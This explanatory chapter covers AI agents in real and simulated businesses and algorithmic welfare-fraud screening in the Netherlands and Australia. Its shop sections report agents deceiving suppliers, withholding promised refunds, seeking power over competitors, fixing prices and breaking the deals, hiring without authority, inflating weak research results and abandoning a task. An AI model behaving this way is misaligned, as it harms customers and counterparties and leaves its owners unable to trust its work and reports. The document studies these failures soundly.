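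The usage study also found that people who understood the subject did better. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the person achieved their goal and the transcript contained hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices' sessions met this standard 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for people with intermediate or greater expertise. Most of the gain came from a working grasp of the subject rather than deep mastery. Knowing how to program mattered less. In sessions that produced code, the verified success rate was 34 per cent for people in software jobs and 29 per cent for everyone else.

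An accountant who has never used Python, for example, can tell Claude exactly which rules a program must enforce when it reconciles two sets of accounts, and can notice when the program mishandles an unusual month-end entry. This knowledge helps because it lets the accountant recognise a wrong result. The farm analysts were also experts, but the agent was recommending one defensible method over another, so there was no error for them to catch.

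The link between expertise and success may not be entirely causal. Anthropic compared sessions with similar kinds of work and similar estimated value, but experts may still have chosen more suitable tasks. Claude also rated both the person's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, so a confident, precise user might score well on both. Anthropic could not see whether anyone used the code afterwards.

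### Learning the skill in the first place

If expertise makes the difference, it matters whether people can still acquire it while an agent does the work. An earlier randomised trial by Anthropic tested this with 52 mostly junior programmers. All knew the programming language Python but not Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. They had to build two features with Trio and then take a quiz without help. While building, half could use an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request.

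The programmers who used AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for those who worked without it. The largest gap was on finding and explaining errors in code, the skill a person most needs when checking an agent's work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some programmers in that group spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

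Scores varied widely with how people used it:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Asked it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood | 2 | 86% |

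The groups were tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so those who scored well may have been keener to learn. The quiz also came within minutes of the task, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later. The comparison between the two randomised groups is stronger evidence, and it suggests that people learn less when they finish a task without working through the difficult parts.

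*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains how this trial fits with the more encouraging usage data. Usage records come mostly from people who already have the skills they are using, while learning experiments mostly recruit people who are still learning them. A person can be in both positions, like a senior programmer using an unfamiliar library. An agent could therefore make today's experts more productive while leaving their successors less able to tell when it is wrong, and usage records would not show this for years.

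### Research without an analyst

Testing agents without a human analyst can show what the analyst contributes. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two human-written papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Neither paper was public, so the agents could not look up the findings. The agents had six days, $3,000 to run the language model, extra computing power for experiments and access to the web. The papers' authors then reviewed the results as they would any conference submission.

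The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help. Both papers still received clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions similar to those the human authors took, but dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as substantive findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. They finished with time left and more than half of the $3,000 unspent, and they broke explicit limits on paper length.

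The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Conference reviewing is also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Neither problem is likely to explain scores this low. The study's more important limit is that it covers only two papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures. They planned further tests with newer models, which may do better.

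Failing to see what was wrong was only part of the agents' problem. They had instructions to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human authors later found and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings, when they needed to design a better experiment or start again.

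## An AI agent running a shop and bargaining for its owner

A shopkeeper who prices badly loses money within days, so an AI agent running a shop gets faster and clearer feedback than it would from a conference reviewer. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems by giving them businesses to run, has put agents in charge of vending machines, a boutique and a café. The agents make nearly all business decisions, while people carry boxes and serve customers.

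### The shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for paying. For about a month in early 2025, the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it under the name Claudius. It was told to make a profit by stocking popular products, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius chose the products, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on the messaging service Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without Claudius knowing, also acted as the wholesaler.

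Claudius was good at finding suppliers, including two for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and it refused orders for harmful substances. But it lost money. One employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others followed, and Claudius sold the cubes for less than it had paid. It also missed a chance to profit when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

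Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. It gave Anthropic employees 25 per cent off, although they were almost its only customers. On a drink that costs $2.40 and sells for $3, that discount turns a profit of 60 cents into a loss of 15 cents. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

The agent also made stranger errors, such as telling customers for a time to send payments to an account that did not exist. On 31 March it described a conversation with an invented Andon Labs employee, and the next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It then invented a meeting at which Anthropic's security team had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke, and went back to normal. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode.

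### A supervisor and a checklist

The shop did much better in its second phase. According to Anthropic's December follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025), weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared, and Claudius had expanded to New York and London. Anthropic had replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and had added a customer database, a web browser, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. A person still checked every purchase from a supplier.

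Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets. Claudius needed Cash's approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But Cash refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these gave up an item's whole price, not just part of it as a discount did. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours.

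Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, so their errors were less likely to cancel out than those of Goldberg's psychologists.

A simple procedure helped more. Claudius now had to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them. Its prices rose and its delivery times lengthened, but both became realistic. Anthropic counts this among the most effective changes, but it can't say how much of the improvement came from procedures and how much from newer models, because it kept changing both. The customers had also grown tired of asking for discounts.

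Less familiar customers soon exposed the agents' remaining weaknesses. According to Futurism, Anthropic and Andon Labs installed a machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom with $1,000 to spend, and its agents ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money.

### The simulated vending machine

Simulation lets researchers test models under identical conditions. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025), the founders of Andon Labs, gave each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. The agent had to email suppliers and then tell a helper program to fill the machine. Another language model wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculated each day's sales from prices, product variety, the weather and the time of year.

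A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the daily fee ten days in a row. The score was the agent's net worth at the end, counting its cash, the money in the machine, and unsold stock at the wholesale price. Each model had five runs, and one person tried the task once, for five hours.

| | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
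| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| One person | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more than the person on average, but it made a profit in only three of its five runs. An owner with a single machine would therefore still run a considerable risk of making no profit.

The bad runs usually started with a small mistake: a supplier's email gave a delivery date, and the agent tried to stock the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived. A person would have checked again in the afternoon. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, treated the $2 daily fee as theft, reported it to the FBI and refused to continue. It had lost $24 by then. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, demanded that a supplier pay $30,926.50 within one second over a $272.50 order that had in fact arrived.

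Backlund and Petersson tested whether the agents failed because their memory had filled up. They found almost no relationship between the day an agent's memory filled up and the day its sales stopped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full.

Even rare failures matter in long tasks if the agent can't recover from them. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance each day of going permanently off course, it has less than a 3 per cent chance of staying on course for a year. At 0.1 per cent a day, its chance is 69 per cent. An agent that notices its mistakes and starts again can keep working despite a much higher error rate.

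Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is now the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, GPT-5.2 finished with $3,591, Gemini 3 with $5,478 and Claude Opus 4.6 with $8,017. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Claude Opus 5 reached $11,182 in July 2026.

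These gains are better evidence than the office shop's recovery that the models themselves have improved, because every model ran the same business. But Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000, nearly six times as much as Opus 5 did, though it calculated this figure rather than having someone play.

### A boutique and a café

Running a real shop with rent and staff has proved harder. Andon Labs had seven vending machines in offices by August 2025, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent named Luna $100,000 and a credit card. The founders say they want to find out where such agents fail, not to build a chain of shops.

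Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, found contractors to prepare the premises, interviewed applicants and hired two shop assistants at $22 to $24 an hour. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article based on New York Times reporting, says that Luna then kept ordering candles. It also bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet and then put them on sale in the shop. The article adds that mistakes in the staff rota closed the shop for several days.

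The shop lost about $13,000 in its first weeks, according to Bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on Bloomberg reporting. Luna calculated that it needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. Rent and one eight-hour shift alone cost about $430 a day. By September, the shop had no customers and was losing money fast, according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Backlund had said in the spring that Luna could do each task individually but might lack "a strategic element" (quoted in Retail Owners Institute's *When an AI agent opens a new store*). In Agrawal and colleagues' terms, Luna could carry out a plan for a shop but lacked the opportunity judgement to see what local people would buy.

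A café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm had a better start. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) appeared about two weeks after the agent, Mona, took over, so curiosity may have brought in some of the trade. Months later the café was still not profitable, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI* (2026), a Vietnamese report. Mona had noticed in the summer that the café was throwing away unsold pastries, so it stopped ordering fresh food. The only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. A barista said lunchtime customers asked for food and walked out. By then Andon Labs had moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model, but the display case was still empty.

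Suppose the café buys 20 pastries a day for $1 each and sells 15 of them for $4 each. It throws away $5 worth of pastries and makes a profit of $40. If it orders none, both the waste and the profit fall to zero. The sales records will never reveal this mistake, because they show that the waste has stopped but not that customers left without buying. Court records have a similar gap, since they don't show what jailed defendants would have done if released.

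People are still responsible for what the agents do. Andon Market's human assistants legally work for Andon Labs, whose staff handle employment matters and sort out pay when Luna cancels a shift. Luna dismissed one worker, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had lost track of the lateness policy it had written and needed a reminder.

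### What a profit target leaves out

An owner who tells a manager to make a profit also expects the manager to obey the law, deal honestly and protect the shop's reputation, but rarely says so. The right decision depends on these unstated values as well as on profit, just as a doctor's decision depends on what the patient values.

Claudius missed the unstated goals mostly out of ignorance. An Anthropic engineer proposed a contract that would fix the price of onions bought in January. Seymour Cash offered 400 pounds at 65 cents, with the shop paying the difference if the market price rose and the customer paying it if the price fell. Another employee then pointed out that American law has banned trading in onion futures since 1958. Few human shopkeepers would have known that either. But after a report of shoplifting, Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a guard for $10 an hour. It had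 no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was well below California's minimum.

In the simulations, newer models broke ordinary standards more deliberately. They were instructed to do whatever it took to maximise the bank balance after a year. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired Snickers bar, then decided not to pay it because "every dollar matters". Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a rival had quoted a lower price. The model also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate his prices.

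Vending-Bench Arena is a version in which several agents compete and can email and trade with one another. In a July 2026 contest, every agent was paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). If three agents split 300 sales evenly at $2.15, each would make $65, while an agent that made all 300 sales at $2.14 would make $192. Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Sol cheated the other agents by breaking the agreement, but the agreement itself would have cheated customers, and human shopkeepers in the United States can go to prison for fixing prices.

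The scoring partly explains this behaviour. The original simulation's sales formula did not include how the agent had treated earlier customers, so refusing a refund could not reduce its later sales. If the newer version works the same way, the agent gains exactly $3 by withholding a $3 refund. In a real shop, if one in ten cheated customers stopped buying, and each of those would have brought in $50 of future profit, withholding a refund would cost the shop $5 on average.

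Models have behaved differently in the same business game, though one could object that bluffing in it is no worse than bluffing in poker, especially when the instructions seem to invite it. Andon Labs reports in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that it found none of the deception or power-seeking it had seen in several earlier Claude models, though Opus 4.8 still took part in some price-fixing. Opus 4.8 also earned less than its predecessors. The post doesn't establish that honesty caused the lower earnings, but an owner who chose a model by its score alone would have passed over the more honest one.

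Owners can write more of their expectations into the instructions, but they can only include the ones they think of. Someone setting up an office fridge, for example, would probably not think to mention onion futures.

### Agents that trade for their owners

An owner can see a shop's losses in its bank balance, but may have no such check when an agent negotiates a single sale. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* describes a marketplace that Anthropic ran for a week in December 2025. Each of 69 employees had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what negotiating style, and Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for each person's agent. The agents then wrote listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

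Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time, though participants did not know this at first. In two versions, Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants later exchanged the goods sold in only one version, where all the agents used Opus and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

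Opus, the stronger model, got better prices for its owners than Haiku did. Among 161 items that sold in at least two versions of the experiment, Opus earned $2.68 more per item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, on an average price of about $20. Opus offered a laboratory-grown ruby at $60 and sold it for $65 after buyers bid it up. Haiku offered the same ruby at $40 and sold it for $35 after a buyer negotiated the price down.

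The owners' instructions made little difference. Sellers who asked for tough bargaining got higher prices, but Anthropic attributes this to the higher opening prices they had set. The participants did not notice the difference between the models. Those with Haiku rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale, and those with Opus rated it at 4.05. Of 28 people who had Haiku in one version and Opus in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

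If the ruby's owner had hoped for $30, she would see a sale at $35 as a success. She would have to compare her sale with the $65 one, which took place in a different version of the market, to learn that she could have got $30 more. Without that comparison, she has no reason to change agents, complain or raise her opening price. The farm analysts also could not tell how much their agent had swayed them, but the ruby's owner lost money that someone else gained.

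The participants were colleagues trading snowboards and ping-pong balls, so the sums were small. An owner could protect herself by looking up recent prices or asking a second agent for a valuation. These checks work for common goods but are much harder for a used folding bicycle with a fault, which Opus sold for $65 and Haiku for $38 to the same buyer.

### Agents on paid client work

Shops and marketplaces test agents on a narrow range of work. GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, is much broader. Professionals with an average of fourteen years of experience wrote the tasks and blindly graded the work. The best 2025 model matched or beat the human expert just under half the time. Margondai and colleagues note that scores had roughly tripled since the 2024 models.

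The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the same autumn, produced very different results. It uses whole projects that freelancers had already completed for clients, such as animations, architectural plans and video games. Graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least equal to the freelancer's. In the first results, the best agent succeeded on fewer than 3 per cent of the projects. Models have improved a good deal since both tests came out, so the contrast between the two results is more informative than either figure.

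Much of the contrast could come from the size of the jobs. In GDPval, the model gets a clear brief and the necessary files, and has to produce something like a report or a spreadsheet. A freelance project may have many parts that must all work together. If an agent does each of ten parts acceptably 70 per cent of the time, and failures are independent, the whole project will be acceptable only about 3 per cent of the time.

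Neither test measures what happens after the work is delivered, as a shop's bank balance does. But a balance shows little about what went wrong, so *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending test, also measures how agents manage individual sites and how their performance changes over time. Cost comparisons can also mislead. Margondai and colleagues point out that claims of models doing GDPval tasks about a hundred times faster and more cheaply than people include only the cost of running the model, not the hours a client spends writing the brief, checking the result and fitting it into other work.

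## Detecting welfare fraud

Unlike a shop owner who risks money by choosing to let an AI agent run the shop, welfare applicants don't choose the software that the government uses to check them. They are still harmed when it wrongly flags them. An investigation can delay money they need for rent, and in Amsterdam officials may ask for bank records or visit an applicant's home unannounced. More than half of the city's investigations of applications find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

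In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a machine-learning system that officials hoped would flag fewer people and find more real errors. The city tested it for bias, consulted outside experts and gave journalists the model, so the project shows what careful work on such a system can achieve.

### What Smart Check predicted

An Amsterdam caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators. Smart Check was meant to take over this first screening. It predicted whether an application was worth investigating, which is a broader question than whether the applicant had committed fraud. It could not reject anyone. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a Dutch government website, one enforcement officer would check whether a flagged application really deserved investigation, a second would investigate it, and an official in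 another department would decide.

The model used 15 facts about each applicant, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age. It also left out postcodes, because they can reveal an applicant's likely ethnic background. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that mostly adds up a separate contribution from each fact, so staff can see what raised a score.

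The outcome label was weaker than the one in cancer screening. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that the city admitted its labels were open to interpretation. A bank statement can prove that someone has an undeclared account, but an official still has to judge whether a discrepancy is serious enough to pursue. The records also covered only people officials had already chosen to investigate, much as court records show only how released defendants behaved.

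### Choosing a measure of fairness

In 2022 the city ran its first model on recent applications, and experts re-examined those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The table shows Lighthouse Reports' figures for that model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
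| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who should not have been | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the last measure and non-Dutch applicants worse by the other three. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is also practical to calculate, because officials need to investigate only the people the model flagged.

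No model that makes mistakes can satisfy every measure when one group's applications deserve investigation more often than another's. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, and 60 applications in the first and 40 in the second deserve investigation. If the model wrongly flags 12 people in each group, the two groups are equal by the city's measure. But an applicant who has done nothing wrong has a 30 per cent chance of being flagged in the first group (12 in 40) and a 20 per cent chance in the second (12 in 60). To give both the same 25 per cent risk, the model would have to wrongly flag 10 people in the first group and 15 in the second.

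The first model failed the city's test. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they automate a decision. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

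To correct the model, data scientists changed how much each past case counted in its training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. They did the reverse among cases that had not deserved it. As a result, the model linked facts common among non-Western applicants less strongly to a need for investigation. It then wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate, but it still wrongly flagged men more often than women, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

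Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that equal averages can hide unequal treatment. Suppose a model wrongly flags 20 per cent of Dutch men and migrant women, and 10 per cent of Dutch women and migrant men. If the four groups are the same size, the rate is 15 per cent for men, women, Dutch people and migrants, so testing for bias by sex and nationality separately would find none.

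### The welfare recipients' objections

The city also consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. Officials first presented the plan in autumn 2021. After the council criticised it, they cut the number of variables and dropped age, but the council still rejected the project. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It called the system disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

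That figure alone doesn't show whether screening is worthwhile. Caseworkers already flagged about 7 per cent of people, so a system that flagged 5 per cent and found the same errors would spare some applicants a needless investigation. The city projected that Smart Check would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. But the council also asked who would benefit, and its members cared more about rising living costs, the paperwork needed to keep a benefit, and the city's distrust of them. A more accurate screening system would not have changed any of these.

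Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because its members feared another scandal. The project went ahead despite the council's opposition. The elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

### The live pilot

In internal tests, the corrected model had been 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. In 2023 the city piloted it on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. It was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, the reverse of both biases in the first test.

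The Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed the same applications as the model during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could compare the model only with how caseworkers had handled earlier applicants, who may have differed from those in the pilot.

Chance may also explain part of the reversal. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the men, a rate 22 per cent higher for women would mean that it wrongly flagged about 26 more women than men. A gap at least that large would arise about 8 per cent of the time even if the model treated men and women equally.

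In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a system with so much bias. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

### Whether better engineering could have saved it

The model flagged too many people, but this was probably easy to fix. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56, and more than half of its training cases had deserved investigation, a far higher share than among ordinary applicants. If half of a model's training cases deserve investigation, a score of 0.56 means odds of 56 to 44. If the model then screens applicants of whom 7 per cent deserve investigation, the odds for the same score fall to 56 × 7 to 44 × 93, or about 1 to 10, which is a probability of 9 per cent. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold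 was too low and that raising it would have been simple.

A higher threshold would probably also have made the remaining flags more accurate. So the pilot, like the Wisconsin bail trial, can't show whether the ranking was poor or only the threshold was badly chosen.

The bias would have been harder to remove. De Koning wanted about another year of testing, which could have shown whether the reversal was real. Engineers could then have reweighted the data again, but correcting one gap had already widened another. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, points out that nobody can really establish discrimination until it has occurred. In a welfare system, some applicants would therefore suffer from mistakes that the city was still looking for.

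Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects that ending the pilot sent applicants back to caseworkers whose bias the city had measured but not corrected. This is a strong reason not to treat the old process as the safe choice, but a weaker argument for Smart Check, because the pilot gave no good evidence that the model was fairer or more accurate than the caseworkers. The city could have used its findings to correct the caseworkers' bias directly. It promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times.

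Better engineering could have reduced needless investigations, but the city would still have had to decide which measure of fairness to use and how suspicious to be of people who need its help. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Such a system could use similar data and methods, and its mistakes would do much less harm.

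### The childcare-benefits scandal

Amsterdam was cautious because of a national scandal. The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and later recovers any overpayment. From 2013 to 2019, the tax authority used a "risk classification model" to choose which applications for childcare and rent benefits officials should check by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes it as a self-learning system that gave people without Dutch nationality higher risk scores. The officials could not see which facts had produced a score.

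Parents could not find out either. Officials asked them to prove that they were entitled to the benefit, but often refused to tell them what was wrong or missing. The authority could demand back everything a family had received, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature or a late payment to a childcare provider. If it had labelled parents as fraudsters and they owed more than €3,000, it automatically assumed that they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused to let them pay in instalments. Some families lost their homes, and some parents divorced under the strain.

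The Pulitzer Center puts the number of parents wrongly accused at nearly 35,000, and Amnesty International reports that 42,000 parents and carers had come forward as victims by 2021. But the model seems to have selected only a minority of the victims. A later study by the Dutch benefits agency, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), found that the model had selected just over 80,000 people for either benefit. About 5,500 of them were recognised victims of the scandal, or roughly one in six of all victims if the total was 35,000. This makes it hard to accept the claim in Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* that an algorithm played a leading role, although officials also used the scores for purposes other than selecting cases.

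The agency also studied whether officials treated people more harshly after the model had selected them. Staff compared 1,200 of the model's cases with 1,200 that the agency had selected in other ways, such as by the size of the benefit, and found little difference. The ordinary procedure was harsh, as the handling of missing documents shows. In 221 of the model's childcare cases, the applicant had not fully answered a request for information, and in 150 of these officials reduced or stopped the benefit without sending a reminder. In the comparison group, they did so in 183 of 197 such cases.

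The agency studied its own conduct, though two outside professors checked the design and results. The comparison cases also came from people the agency already considered high-risk, so the study can't show that the treatment was fair. It suggests that the model mainly influenced whom officials examined, while strict rules and the officials who applied them caused most of the harm. With an unbiased model, officials would have treated other families the same way.

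Responsibility fell mostly on institutions. The data protection authority found in 2020 that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority the following year. A parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. Within the agency, it was harder to say who was responsible, because the officials who cut benefits had neither chosen the cases nor built the model. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter on fairness and machine learning, argues that software often disperses accountability in this way, because nobody seems to have made the decision.

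### One mistake repeated

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, caused this kind of harm with a fixed rule instead of learned scores. It took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while receiving benefits. Suppose a student earned nothing while receiving benefits for half the year, then earned $26,000 from a job in the other half. The rule attributed $1,000 to every fortnight and treated the student's accurate reports as false.

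Officials used to investigate such mismatches before claiming a debt. Under Robodebt, people who received a notice had to disprove the debt themselves, often with payslips from years earlier. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, the judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

Caseworkers make mistakes too, but their mistakes are less consistent. Suppose twenty caseworkers each wrongly refuse 5 per cent of applications, for various reasons. Someone they refuse may succeed by applying again or reaching a different caseworker. Suppose instead that a program wrongly refuses every household with a lodger, and 5 per cent of households have one. The program makes the same number of mistakes, but it refuses these households however often they apply.

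When the same mistake is repeated across many cases, a single correction can fix them all. But someone has to find the mistake first, and the people it affects are badly placed to do so. Each sees only their own refusal and can't tell that thousands of others were refused for the same reason.

An automated system can also lack a way to record the fact that would expose its mistake. The textbook chapter describes a program that assessed whether people with illnesses should receive a carer. One of its questions was about foot problems, and an assessor recorded that one person had none because that person was an amputee. This resembles Meehl's broken leg, except that the assessor knew the decisive fact but could not enter it on the form.

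A right of appeal helps only people who can use it. The Dutch model selected almost 93,000 applications, and officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of them. People filed 3,700 formal objections, or about one for every sixteen of those decisions. Some of the decisions were surely correct, but a parent who does not know what the authority thinks is wrong with an application can hardly write a good objection. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which even the prospect of a right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly.

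### Laws that require a person

The main legal response has been to give people a right to human involvement. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. They are allowed when a contract requires them, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises them with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

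The word "solely" leaves a large gap in Article 22. Officials made the final decision in both Dutch systems, so a government could argue that the article did not apply. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A welfare applicant could make a similar argument about a risk score, but would have to show how much the score influenced the official.

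Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, requires human involvement to be meaningful. Its guidance says that reviewers must have the authority and competence to reject a recommendation, and must weigh other relevant factors instead of approving it routinely. This is a test of real authority, as Agrawal and colleagues use the term. A caseworker who has two minutes per file and never overrules the program would probably not meet this standard.

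Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for welfare. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in July. They now take effect in December 2027 for uses such as welfare.

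California applied a similar idea to employment in 2026 with a law on firing decisions that an AI system makes alone. The effect of such a law depends on what the manager has to do. If the manager only has to approve the system's choice, an employer can comply without changing who gets fired.

### Green's objection and the replies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, examined 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight. He argues that the policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. The policies may therefore make matters worse, because an agency can adopt a flawed system on the grounds that a person will check it, then blame that person when it fails. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, quote his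 warning that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". They add that the public is often reassured that a system has a "human in the loop" without being told what the human does.

In its register entry for Smart Check, Amsterdam promised three human steps after a flag, training for staff and instructions to guard against automation bias. These safeguards seem to meet most legal tests for meaningful human involvement, but they would not have shown whether the model was better than the city's caseworkers, which officials learned by testing it.

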